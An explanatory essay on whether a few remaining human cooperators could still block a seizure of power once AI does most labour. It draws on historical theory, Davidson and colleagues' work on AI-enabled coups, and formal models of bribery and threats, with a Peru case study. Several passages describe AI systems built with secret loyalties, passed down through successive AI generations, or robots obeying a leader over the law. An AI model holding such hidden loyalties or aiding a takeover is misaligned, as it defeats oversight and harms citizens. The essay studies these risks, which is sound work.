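# Whether a few remaining human holders can still stop a seizure of power

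## The refusal check and the dispute over the last people needed

To seize power is to take or keep control of a state by illegitimate means. A seizure may be a sudden coup, usually by army officers, or a slow process in which a sitting leader dismantles the limits on the office. In both cases the person at the centre can do very little alone. Soldiers have to hold the streets, officials have to issue orders and pay salaries, and a large workforce has to keep the ports and power stations running. Any of these people can refuse, but more often they delay, ask for the order in writing, or leak it to a newspaper. The refusal check is the limit that such resistance puts on would-be rulers. It works in dictatorships as well as in democracies, because ruling any country takes other people's labour.

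If AI systems come to do most of that labour, the check weakens. It may not vanish, since humans might still be needed to provide signatures, give military commands or maintain the machines. People disagree about whether those few humans could still stop a seizure of power, and the ideas on both sides are much older than the technology.

### Rule by consent of the helpers

The sixteenth-century French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him. They can bring him down without fighting if they stop serving him. La Boétie also noted that only five or six people influence the tyrant directly, while some six hundred depend on those few and thousands more depend on the six hundred.

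Hume generalized the point in *Of the First Principles of Government*, arguing that the governed always have force on their side, so rulers can rely only on opinion. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume ranked fear and the hope of reward below opinion because one man's bodily strength reaches only a short way, and a tyrant can frighten people only if they believe that others will carry out his threats.

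The political theorist Hannah Arendt built on this tradition in *On Violence* (1969), which separated power from violence. She defined power as people acting together, and it lasts only as long as the group does. Violence relies on implements and, up to a point, doesn't require many people. She observed that governments have always outgunned their populations, but that this advantage lasts only while soldiers are prepared to use their guns. In the Hungarian revolution, the weapons changed hands within hours. She conceded that a tyrant might have rather few helpers in violence, but held that there would always be some.

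Arendt saw one development, robot soldiers, that could overturn all this. They would eliminate the human factor, she wrote, and might let "one man with a push button" destroy whomever he pleased. Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), a post on the blog of Bard College's Hannah Arendt Center, reproduces the passage. She had some reason to think the prospect was close. In *Reflections on Violence*, the magazine version of the essay, Arendt (1969) quoted a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", though it was badly wrong about the date.

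### The claim that loyal AI removes the need for people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, extended the worry from soldiers to nearly everyone a ruler depends on. Even dictators today need personnel for their armies, civil servants for their ministries and workers for their economies, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically possible to replace those people with systems that are "singularly loyal", obeying one person or a small group. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, because machines could do the strikers' jobs. After a successful coup, the new ruler could also replace the human allies who had helped.

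The report describes how this might happen without anyone planning a coup at the start. In its scenario, tension with a rival power is rising, and military officials hurry to buy AI-controlled robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

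The head of an AI company could also instruct its AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that, until armies and ministries were running on AI systems and nobody else knew whom they really obeyed. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to overcome opponents through planning, persuasion and hacking.

Davidson and colleagues' claims depend on AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills a seizure requires, and on robots that can fully replace a soldier. Both were well beyond what existed when they published in April 2025. They also don't expect loyalty to a leader to be the default. They anticipate heavy pressure for military and government AI to follow the law, but fear that leaders with real authority will push against it, above all in a crisis.

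In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalled a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back. It had the guns, but much of society was dissatisfied with how it governed and would not cooperate. Davidson added that powerful enough AI might let such a government replace the uncooperative parts of society. But the replacement might be only partial. A government that could automate its army and tax offices, but not the running of its data centres, would still depend on the people who run them.

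### Two arguments about the last people

A form of cooperation is a kind of help that a seizure of power needs, such as soldiers' obedience or a legal signature. A residual human chokepoint is a form of cooperation that must still come from humans after AI can supply the others. Its holders are the people whose cooperation counts there.

On one view a single chokepoint is enough. This is the weakest-link argument:

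1. A seizure of power needs several forms of cooperation, and it fails if any one of them is missing.
2. AI cannot supply at least one of these forms, so it must come from humans.
3. Humans can refuse.
4. Therefore one form that AI cannot supply is enough to stop the seizure.

The opposing view accepts that a chokepoint may exist and denies that it settles anything. This is the capture argument:

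1. A would-be ruler can get past holders either by capture, which means getting their cooperation through bribes, threats or deception or by putting other people in their place, or by bypass, which means going ahead without it.
2. What matters is therefore how hard the remaining holders are to win over or to do without.
3. As AI takes over the other forms of cooperation, a handful of people may remain where there used to be an army.
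4. A handful is easier to win over or do without than an army.
5. Therefore the refusal check can fail even though one form of cooperation still has to come from humans.

The weakest-link argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. Its conclusion requires that people will refuse, not only that they can. Its defenders fairly reply that automating the infantry does not by itself make an engineer or a judge more willing to cooperate, so the last cooperation needed may be as hard to obtain as before.

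Hume's remark about threats counts against that reply. In the past, an official who defied a ruler was partly protected because the ruler needed other people to make the arrest and guard the cell, and they might be reluctant to do it. A ruler with loyal machines for police can carry out threats without helpers who might refuse. A ruler who has stopped paying an army can also spend the savings on the few people who are still needed. Automating other jobs can therefore make a holder much easier to coerce or buy off, even if the holder's own job doesn't change.

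The capture argument depends most on its fourth premise, and Hume gave early support for that premise too. He imagined members of the British House of Commons bound to vote as their constituents instructed. The Crown would then have to win over the people at every vote, instead of using its influence at an election once every seven years, and no skill, popularity or revenue could keep that up. This implies that a king can win over a few hundred members who are free to vote as they please, but not a whole population.

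Large groups are not always so hard to win over, though. On AXRP, Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. In the book's account of military coups, soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they think will win. A plotter with a tenth of the army can seize the prominent buildings, broadcast a declaration of victory and frighten the main commanders into silence. Even if the other nine-tenths prefer the old government, they will join the plotter if each soldier believes the rest have done so.

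This is correlated compliance, in which holders give way together because they share a pressure, a belief or a superior. A would-be ruler can treat an army that behaves this way as a single target. Large numbers protect a state when people decide more or less separately, so premise 4 depends on that condition. Small groups may also have an advantage, because the only person able to sign a decree does not have the conscript's excuse that refusing would change nothing.

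### Counting forms and counting holders

Much of the disagreement arises because the weakest-link argument is about whether any form of cooperation must still come from humans, while the capture argument is about how many people hold it. The number of holders varies widely. A royal signature has one, the obedience of a conscript army has hundreds of thousands, and a population's willingness to keep turning up for work has millions.

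We can learn almost nothing about how strong the check is from the statement that "humans are still needed for one thing." If AI takes over nine of ten forms of cooperation and millions of people hold the tenth, a would-be ruler is not much better off than before. The ruler is much better off if the tenth belongs to three technicians in the same corridor, although both cases leave exactly one human chokepoint. It also matters whether the ruler must win over any one of the holders, a majority or all of them, and simple models of probability and bribery show that this rule sharply changes how hard the task is.

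Assessing an actual chokepoint means finding out whether the seizure needs the holders' cooperation and whether they will withhold it under pressure.

The answer to the first question is often less obvious than the law makes it look. A constitution may require a minister's signature, but the troops may move without it. Or the seizure may only need most people to stay out of the way. Davidson argued on AXRP that if a tenth of a future automated army were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the tenth would be enough. Likewise, if inaction by human holders helps the plotter as much as obedience would, they can't stop the seizure just by declining to take part.

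The question about pressure matters only where the holders' cooperation is necessary. It concerns what those particular people want and fear, what they believe about everyone else, and who could quickly replace them.

### Five ways past a holder

Four of the five ways to get past a holder are kinds of capture, and the fifth is bypass. In the table below, the examples of threat, deception and replacement come from Davidson's account on AXRP of how coups work without AI. The bypass example comes from Davidson and colleagues.

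| Way past a holder | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | The holder complies in return for money, office or favours | Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid judges and politicians in the years before the government fell in 2000 |
| Threat | The holder complies to avoid harm | Plotters warn the main army commanders to say nothing |
| Deception | The holder complies because of a false belief | A plotter tells a meeting of top officers that all of them have already agreed to the coup |
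| Replacement | Someone more willing takes the holder's post | A head of state fills the courts with loyalists |
| Bypass | The seizure goes ahead without the holder | AI systems do the work of people on strike |

Replacing an official is different from bypassing one. A president who dismisses a stubborn official still needs somebody in the post, and the successor may be stubborn too. Handing the official's work to a machine removes that need. Each dismissal also takes time and attracts attention, which gives opponents something to organise around, whereas a bypass may give them no such opportunity. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggested that a leader with a vast and very fast AI workforce might go around checks and balances, which evolved over centuries to work at human speed.

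Bribery has a weakness specific to the AI case. If Davidson and colleagues are right that a new ruler could later replace even close allies with machines, any reward that depends on the ruler's future gratitude is worth little, and a clear-sighted holder would refuse or ask for payment in advance. Threats don't have this weakness because the ruler only becomes more able to carry them out.

### A forecast that depends on who is left in the way

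Forecasts of extreme concentrations of power depend on these same obstacles, even when they use different terms. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 26 November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The post lists several routes to that outcome and the main obstacle on each.

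Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company alone come to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. When the head of that government is a partner in the scheme, much of the government works for the scheme instead of against it, and the remaining obstacle is the people inside the state who can still refuse. The higher figure for such routes implies that nonplus does not expect those people to be a dependable barrier.

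The number deserves little weight. The author acknowledges that the ranges are wide and that they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more fine-grained gut estimates. Someone who thought judges, officers and civil servants were harder to win over could get a much lower figure from the same routes and model.

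## How numbers and decision rules change the cost of capture

Suppose a seizure of power needs five forms of cooperation, and the plotter has an independent 80% chance of getting each. The chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If AI supplies four of them with certainty, the chance of success rises to 80%, because only the fifth is still uncertain.

Suppose a plotter has secured everything except one form of cooperation that must still come from humans. Let c be the probability of obtaining it. If the plotter can't succeed without it, refusal stops the seizure with probability 1 − c. Some check therefore survives whenever c is below 1, as in the weakest-link argument, but if c is 0.8, the check will usually fail. If a plotter who is refused can manage without the cooperation with probability b, the chance that refusal stops the seizure falls to (1 − c)(1 − b).

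Economists call this kind of production, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, an O-ring process. Joshua Gans's essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, in Agglomerations, explains that one weak link in such a process reduces the value of the whole effort. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* uses a formal model to show that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Likewise, the value to a plotter of securing one of the five forms of cooperation depends on the other four. Raising the chance of securing the last form from 80% to 90% adds about four percentage points to the plotter's chance of success if the others each stand at 80%, and ten points if they are certain. Once they are certain, the plotter should then be willing to pay almost two and a half times as much for the last holder's cooperation, or for a machine that makes the holder unnecessary.

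### One holder, a majority or all of them

The size of c depends on how many people hold the last form and how many of them must comply. Suppose there are n holders, each complies with probability p independently of the others, and the plotter needs at least k of them. Then

c = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. The table sets p at 30% and changes only the decision rule.

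| Whose compliance the plotter needs | Chance of getting it (c) | Worth of the check (1 − c) |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Two of three | 0.216 | 0.784 |
| All three | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| Any one of three | 0.657 | 0.343 |
| Any one of ten, tried in turn | 0.972 | 0.028 |

The last row describes a ruler who turns to another official each time one refuses, as Richard Nixon did at the US Justice Department in 1973. Only one person holds the post at a time, as in the first row, but the check has almost disappeared. So the number of people who could fill a post, and the number of dismissals the ruler can get away with, can matter more than the number of people in it. The constant 30% is a simplification, because a ruler will look for more pliable successors, which raises p, while the growing scandal may make each candidate warier.

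For large groups, the formula mostly gives probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If a plotter needs a majority of 1,001 people to comply, and each complies with probability 40%, the plotter's chance of success is less than one in a billion. If each complies with probability 60%, the chance of failure is equally small. With a single holder, the same change would raise the plotter's chance of success only from 40% to 60%.

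### When many people give way together

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each person decides independently. If all ten members of a board must comply and each has a separate 30% chance of doing so, the plotter succeeds about 6 times in a million. If there is also a 20% chance that something makes all ten yield at once, such as an order from a shared superior or a rumour that the others have already signed, the chance of unanimity rises to about 20%, more than 30,000 times higher.

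This can happen even if no member is individually more likely to comply. If each complies 12.5% of the time when the shared pressure is absent, each one's overall chance of complying is still 30%, but all ten comply about a fifth of the time. Someone who assessed the members one by one would miss this danger.

Although correlated compliance weakens the check where the ruler needs many people to agree, it strengthens the check where the ruler needs only one and can keep looking. Suppose ten possible appointees to a post share a professional code so strong that either all of them would sign an illegal order or none would. Trying all ten is then no better than trying one, and the ruler's chance of finding someone to sign is 0.30, rather than the 0.972 it would be if they decided independently.

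Armies are the best-studied large groups that move together. Singh, whose account of coups Davidson relied on, used 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, which he defines as one of those "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a 2017 review of Singh's book by the historian Danny Orbach, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. Self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers mattered more. Singh therefore advises plotters who capture a radio station to declare victory rather than argue that their cause is just.

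The example of the 1,001 people suggests why such a broadcast can be so effective. If a message raises every soldier's chance of complying from 40% to 60%, the plotter goes from almost certain to fail to almost certain to succeed. Individual differences average out in a large group, which makes the group hard to sway by pressuring people one at a time, but also means that pressure on everyone at once can greatly change the outcome even if it shifts each person only modestly.

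Opponents of a coup can exploit this too. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but his supporters spread the impression that soldiers were deserting the junta in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

Orbach accepts Singh's general theory but objects that seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana and that the data start only in 1950. The start date excludes the Tokyo rising of February 1936, in which undecided officers were considering joining the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. Because officers regarded him as divine, nobody of importance could support the rebels after that. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the country through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded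 the tanks.

The Tokyo case gives some support to the weakest-link argument. The emperor's refusal mattered because thousands of other people followed his lead, so the value of a single holder can exceed 1 − c when that person's refusal sways others. This effect depends on there being other people to sway. If machines have replaced the soldiers, a public refusal changes the outcome only if the machines' instructions make them respond to it.

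### Dividing the prize

Bribery seems at first to favour the capture argument strongly. If control of a country were worth $10 billion to a plotter who was willing to spend it all on bribes, five holders could get $2 billion each, while half a million soldiers could get only $20,000 each. Few soldiers would risk execution for $20,000, but $2 billion is more than almost any official has ever had to refuse. These sums are upper limits, and real bribes can be far smaller, as they were for the Peruvian judges and politicians whom Montesinos bribed.

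Selectorate theory applies the same arithmetic to government in general. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) distinguish the winning coalition, the smallest set of people whose support keeps a leader in power, from the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing leaders. When the coalition is small, leaders reward its members with private goods, such as money and privileges. As it grows, each member's share shrinks, and leaders do better by providing effective public policy that benefits everyone. A ruler who needs five chokepoint holders and otherwise relies on machines has a very small coalition and therefore little reason to govern well.

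The larger the selectorate, the more easily a leader can find new supporters, so current members of the coalition fear losing their place and stay loyal for less. The nearest equivalent at a chokepoint is the pool of people able to do the job. If only the five engineers who run a system understand it, each can bargain hard. If 5,000 people could take over within a week, the same five posts become easy to control.

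The evidence for the theory's larger claims is contested. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that the statistical technique behind them induces omitted-variable bias, so effects attributed to the coalition's size may come from something the analysis left out. *Coups* (2025), a more recent extension of the theory, finds that coups are likely when the coalition is close to the size at which its members benefit least. That size is small or intermediate, so a small coalition shouldn't be assumed to be contented. The $2 billion shares show what a plotter could afford to pay a few people, but a ruler who feels secure may pay much less.

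### Buying a committee for almost nothing

Dividing the prize also assumes that the plotter must pay every member of a group what compliance costs that member. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that this assumption can fail completely when a group decides by vote. Suppose three people vote on a measure that needs two votes to pass, and each will lose 10 if it does. A briber promises each of them 11 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive, and 0.01 for a yes vote that doesn't. Each voter then faces these outcomes:

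| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0.01 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −10 + 11 = 1 |
| Both yes | −10 | −10 + 0.01 = −9.99 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the briber owes each voter 0.01. The briber pays 0.03 in total to pass a measure that leaves the voters worse off by a combined 30.

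If one person with the same preferences had decided alone, the briber would have had to pay just over 10. The trick works in a committee of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity. At the same token payment, bribing a parliament of 1,001 would cost only 10.01, about as much as bribing the lone decision-maker. The capture argument's fourth premise, that a few people are easier to win over than many, is therefore unreliable for bodies that vote.

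Talking to one another doesn't protect the voters. In a draft of the same paper, Dal Bó (2004) uses the example of three neighbours voting on a developer's plan to build over their shared green space. They can all promise to vote no, but each still does better by voting yes, whatever the other two do.

A unanimity rule defeats the scheme. If the measure needs all three votes, each yes vote is decisive when all three vote yes, so the briber would owe each voter 11. The briber can't reduce the total below 30 without leaving someone better off voting no.

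Holding voters individually accountable raises the cost of capture less than one might expect. Suppose each of three voters loses L if a measure passes, and anyone who votes yes also loses d whether or not it passes, because constituents punish the vote or it troubles the voter's conscience. Dal Bó shows that the cheapest bribe costs the smaller of 2(L + d) and 3d. If L is 10 and d is 4, that is 12. The briber compensates voters for the shame of voting yes but pays nothing for the harm the measure does to them, and this remains true until d reaches 20, twice the harm. Holders' fear of personal consequences for complying, such as prosecution or disgrace, raises the price of a majority far more reliably than their dislike of the result.

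A secret ballot can raise or lower the price of bribing the voters. If the briber can't see how individuals voted and can only reward the outcome, the price rises to 20, because two of the three voters need full compensation. But secrecy also removes any part of d that comes from being seen to vote the wrong way. If all of d comes from being seen, open voting is safer in this example only when d is above about 6.7.

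Binding agreements among the voters offer the strongest protection. Voters could sign a contract under which anyone who votes yes pays a heavy penalty to those who vote no, which would let them raise the price of a bribe as high as they like. Few judges or legislators could sign or enforce such a contract, though party discipline provides some of the same protection. A simpler safeguard is a rule that lets members switch to unanimity after they hear the offers. If any single member can trigger the switch, the briber can no longer pass a measure that harms the members more than it benefits the briber. If all three must agree to switch, the briber can block it by compensating only one of them, at a cost of 10.

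### Why a bigger committee can cost less

Dal Bó's scheme works only if the briber can make payment depend on everyone's votes together. Simply paying for individual yes votes can also be cheap. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, study a buyer who does this and wants to be certain of winning. In their model, members don't know how strongly the others object to the measure, and each member's loss if it passes is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

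In a committee of three that needs two votes, offering all three members the same bribe costs much less than bribing only two. If only two are bribed, both know they are decisive, so each might demand as much as 1, for a total of 2. When all three are offered a bribe, each might not be decisive, so they weigh the bribe against their loss multiplied by the chance of being decisive. Suppose every member accepts if their loss is below some cutoff v. The chance that exactly one of the other two accepts is then 2v(1 − v), so a member right at the cutoff expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by voting yes. This expected loss peaks at 8/27, when v is two-thirds. Offering each member slightly more than 8/27 therefore leaves no stable way for them to hold out, and the buyer gets all three for a total of about 0.89.

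For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the general formula for the cost is m × C(n, m) × (m/n)ᵐ × (1 − m/n)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, where n is the number of members and m is the number of votes needed. It gives the following costs.

| Members | Votes needed | Cost of certain capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 101 | 51 | About 4 |
| 101 | 101 | 101 |

Adding members without raising the number of votes needed makes the committee cheaper to bribe, because each vote is less likely to decide the outcome. A majority of 101 people costs only about four times as much as one person. Requiring unanimity restores the full price. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), an earlier version of the work, also found that when the threshold is strict, capture is more expensive if members' losses vary widely, because a buyer who needs nearly everyone can't avoid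 the members who would lose most. With a low threshold, this variation can have the opposite effect, because members find it harder to predict one another and hold out together.

This method works only if the offers are public. If the buyer approaches members in private, each suspects that the buyer has bribed only as many people as necessary, which would make their own vote decisive. In the committee of three, the price then goes back up to 2. Most plotters can't advertise bribes for treason, so a court or parliament facing a conspiracy may be better protected than the table suggests. However, the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa came surprisingly close to advertising his bribes. According to the testimony of a former associate, he tried to reach as many jurors as possible before a 1962 trial and carried on after one of them reported an approach. One juror settled for his promise to support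 a promotion. The two economists think he wanted the jurors to believe he had already bought the jury.

These models fit parliaments, courts and election boards, where a vote binds everyone. They apply to technicians only when some can do the work without the rest. If any two of three engineers can keep a data centre running, each has the same reason to think that refusing alone would be useless.

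### Adding threats to bribes

A plotter who can hurt people needs less money for bribes. Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials the choice of "plata o plomo", silver or lead. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models an official who must choose between a bribe and a punishment. The official gives in if the bribe and the avoided punishment together are worth at least enough to make up for a Guilty conscience and the risk of being caught. If making up for these takes 100, a credible threat of harm worth 60 reduces the bribe needed to 40.

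Threats also have the advantage that they have to be carried out only when an official refuses, so they take fewer resources when officials are more likely to give in. In the model, when punishment takes fewer resources, threats are harsher, bribes are smaller and capture is more frequent. A ruler with loyal automated police would need fewer resources to punish officials.

Threats also avoid the problem of dividing a prize among many people. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. Because FARC had made the same threat to all of them, two killings could frighten hundreds. Still, slightly more than half of the 463 had not resigned by then, even though the threat was plainly real.

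Making officials more expensive to bribe can push criminals towards violence. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, but that higher pay also exposed them to more criminal violence. Over time, threats also stop capable people from applying for a post, whether or not its current holder gives in. Years of intimidation may therefore already have influenced who holds the post by the time a plotter needs the holder's signature.

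### Hold-up and the ruler's promises

Defenders of the weakest-link argument can reply that an indispensable holder has the bargaining power to demand a large share of the gains, a problem economists call hold-up. If a plotter and one such holder split the $10 billion prize evenly, each gets $5 billion. If there are five such holders and all six people take equal shares, the plotter keeps less than $1.7 billion.

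Hold-up makes capture more expensive but doesn't make refusal much more likely, because a holder who asks for half of the prize wants the seizure to succeed. The demands stop the seizure only when they add up to more than the plotter can pay, which is more likely with several holders than with one. Three holders who each insist on 40% of the prize are asking for 120% of it, while a single holder who insists on 40% leaves the plotter with 60% and a strong reason to agree.

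A holder also loses this bargaining position if somebody else could do the job. A holder can't charge $5 billion when a colleague would sign for $10 million, and a plotter facing a $5 billion demand would rather spend $1 billion on a machine that replaces them both. This reply is therefore strongest where several people must all agree and none of them can be replaced quickly.

The other reply is that holders can't trust a ruler who will soon be able to do without them. Dictators have reason to keep paying their supporters because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, those supporters can abandon or overthrow them. A ruler with loyal machines would no longer have that reason. A holder who thinks there is only a 1% chance of being paid should value a promised $2 billion at $20 million.

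Even after such a large discount, many officials would find $20 million tempting, but the same doubt would cut a soldier's promised $20,000 to $200. Distrust of the ruler therefore protects large groups more than small ones. A wealthy plotter can also pay in advance, although the holder might keep the money and still refuse. Timing the payments is easiest for ongoing work, such as maintenance, because the ruler can pay month by month. But both sides know the payments will last only until the ruler finds a substitute.

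Past supporters of dictators have often accepted poor guarantees. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) describes dictators as notoriously untrustworthy allies who gain power at their supporters' expense, and asks why even coalitions strong enough to resist sometimes don't. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found in *Political Life Cycles* (2023) that leaders provide fewer total benefits the longer they stay in power, although a growing share of those benefits is private rewards. All those leaders needed human supporters, so their record probably makes an AI-backed ruler's promises look safer than they would be.

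Voters' doubts can also defeat Dal Bó's nearly free bribe, because it relies on promising a large payment that the briber never expects to make. In the example, a voter who is less than 91% sure of receiving the 11 would expect to lose by casting a decisive yes vote. The briber can respond by promising 1,000 instead, which costs nothing if no vote is decisive, but this works only on voters who think the briber has that much money. In a 2003 revision of an earlier draft, Dal Bó noted that a reputation for wealth could save a briber money.

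A threat includes a promise, since it works only if people who comply expect less harm than people who refuse. If a holder expects harm worth 100 for refusing, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the ruler will inflict the same harm later anyway, complying reduces the expected harm only from 100 to 70. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about coups. In its model, a reputation for savagery helps plotters up to a point, after which "a junta feared enough is a junta not worth joining". Fear of a ruler's later betrayal can therefore protect a chokepoint, but a holder who faces certain death for refusing and only probable death for complying still has a reason to comply.

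## The price of judges, politicians and broadcasters in Peru, 1998 to 2000

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service, the SIN, under President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed legislators, judges and broadcasters one by one and kept records of what he paid them, so the models of bribery can be compared with real prices.

Fujimori was a political novice when he won the presidency in 1990, amid hyperinflation and a Maoist insurgency. In 1992 he closed Congress, suspended the constitution and gained control over the judges. Elections resumed in 1995, and Peru again had the outward form of a democracy. But Fujimori wanted a third term, which the constitution forbade. He needed a compliant Congress and elections board to get past the ban, and friendly television coverage to win the 2000 election. Montesinos, a former army officer who later worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers,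 set out to secure all three.

### The price list

*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reconstructs the prices paid during Fujimori's last three years in power. It uses transcripts, published by Peru's Congress, of 66 of Montesinos's meetings, most of which he had secretly recorded himself. It also uses some of the receipts he made people sign, which a Peruvian journalist supplied, as well as congressional reports, insiders' memoirs and interviews, including with the chief prosecutors. Because many of the witnesses had reasons to lie, McMillan and Zoido looked for more than one source for figures based on testimony.

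| Who took the money | Usual monthly bribe | Official monthly pay | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 each | About $4,500, plus $4,500 for expenses (1995) | Under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 each | Roughly a third to a half of the bribe | Perhaps $250,000 for judges of all ranks |
| Television channels | $1.5 million for Channel 4, $500,000 for Channel 2 | None, as the owners were private businesspeople | Over $3 million |

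The total for judges is the least reliable figure. The receipts add up to about $100,000, and McMillan and Zoido could only guess that each one covered a month. The other $150,000 is their estimate for 26 judges who reportedly took bribes of unknown size. They assumed that the Supreme Court judges among them got about as much as their colleagues and that the rest got $3,000 each, a figure they thought was probably too high.

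The monthly total for television depends on how much Channel 5 received. Channel 4 signed a contract for $9 million over six months, and Channel 2 signed one for $3 million. McMillan and Zoido write that Channel 5 received about as much as Channel 2, which would bring the total for the three channels to $2.5 million a month. But they also list a $9 million deal with Ernesto Schutz, one of Channel 5's shareholders. If that deal also covered six months, the total was $3.5 million a month.

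These totals don't describe any single month, either. Channel 2's contract ran until 9 April 2000, the day of the election's first round, while the opposition politicians made their deals in April and May. The politicians' commitments also lasted longer. One of them, Mario González Inga, promised to support Fujimori's party for a five-year term. Paying the politicians nearly $300,000 a month for five years would have cost almost $18 million, twice the value of Channel 4's contract. Television cost far more per month, but Montesinos was buying it for an election campaign.

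### Why legislators and judges came cheap

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to join it and another five to stay in their own parties as informants. The twelve defectors gave the party two more votes than it needed, so no single defector's vote was decisive, but most of them still got more than twice their official salary.

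Some politicians bargained well with Montesinos. One congressman turned down $5,000 a month, saying he would spend it in a week, and got $20,000. Ruby Rodríguez de Aguilar, whose husband, a mayor, advised her throughout, held out for about three weeks and got $50,000. Montesinos also paid members of Fujimori's own party and cabinet, including a prime minister who confessed to receiving $30,000 a month. McMillan and Zoido suggest that because Fujimori had entered politics without a party, he had to buy the loyalty that other leaders get from an established one.

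Judges had even less bargaining power because the government had made them easy to replace. A judicial "reform" in 1995 created provisional judges, whom the government could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73% of the judiciary. Montesinos could steer a sensitive case in the lower courts to a friendly judge, but in the Supreme Court he needed three of the five votes.

He controlled the armed forces mainly through promotions, which cost him nothing. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy.

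### Whether a higher price means a stronger check

Montesinos paid his largest bribes to television channels, and McMillan and Zoido conclude from this that television was the strongest check on the government. He paid a typical channel owner about a hundred times as much as a politician, and he paid Channel 4 five times as much as all the bribed opposition politicians together.

"How to Subvert Democracy: Montesinos in Peru" gives two reasons why Montesinos paid television owners more than judges or politicians. The first is that he needed only a majority in Congress or on a court, but he needed every widely watched channel, since any one of them could expose him. Each owner could therefore hold out for a high price, however many of the others had already taken bribes. The second is that television reached almost everyone. A citizen who learns of a crime by the government has little reason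 to protest alone, but a broadcast also lets people know that everyone else has heard about it.

They formalize this second argument by letting V(M, J) be what Montesinos gains from his control, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for the judges. They argue that V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0. This means that controlling the judges benefits him only if he also controls the media.

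Channel owners were rich, so they could have received larger bribes than judges even if television were no stronger a check than the courts. McMillan and Zoido accept that a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed the owners. Judges took bribes of between one and a half and four times their salaries. If a channel owner was used to making $400,000 a month, the same multiples would give a bribe of between $600,000 and $1.6 million, which is about what the big channels got.

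McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were heavily in debt, which is said to be why their owners were ready to sell. This only weakens the objection, because someone with large debts may be eager for money but have no use for a small amount. In a videotaped negotiation described in the newspaper report *Camera Has Turned on Peru's TV Stations*, Schutz told Montesinos, "I have big needs -- at least $12 million". When Montesinos offered $9 million, Schutz said he couldn't manage on that. Schutz may have been using his hold-up power or may simply have owed a lot of money.

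The channels also sold propaganda, not only silence. Just before an election, Channel 2 agreed to refuse all advertising by candidates unless Montesinos asked for it, and to let him shape its news programmes. Part of its $500,000 a month probably made up for lost advertising, and part was a fee for propaganda.

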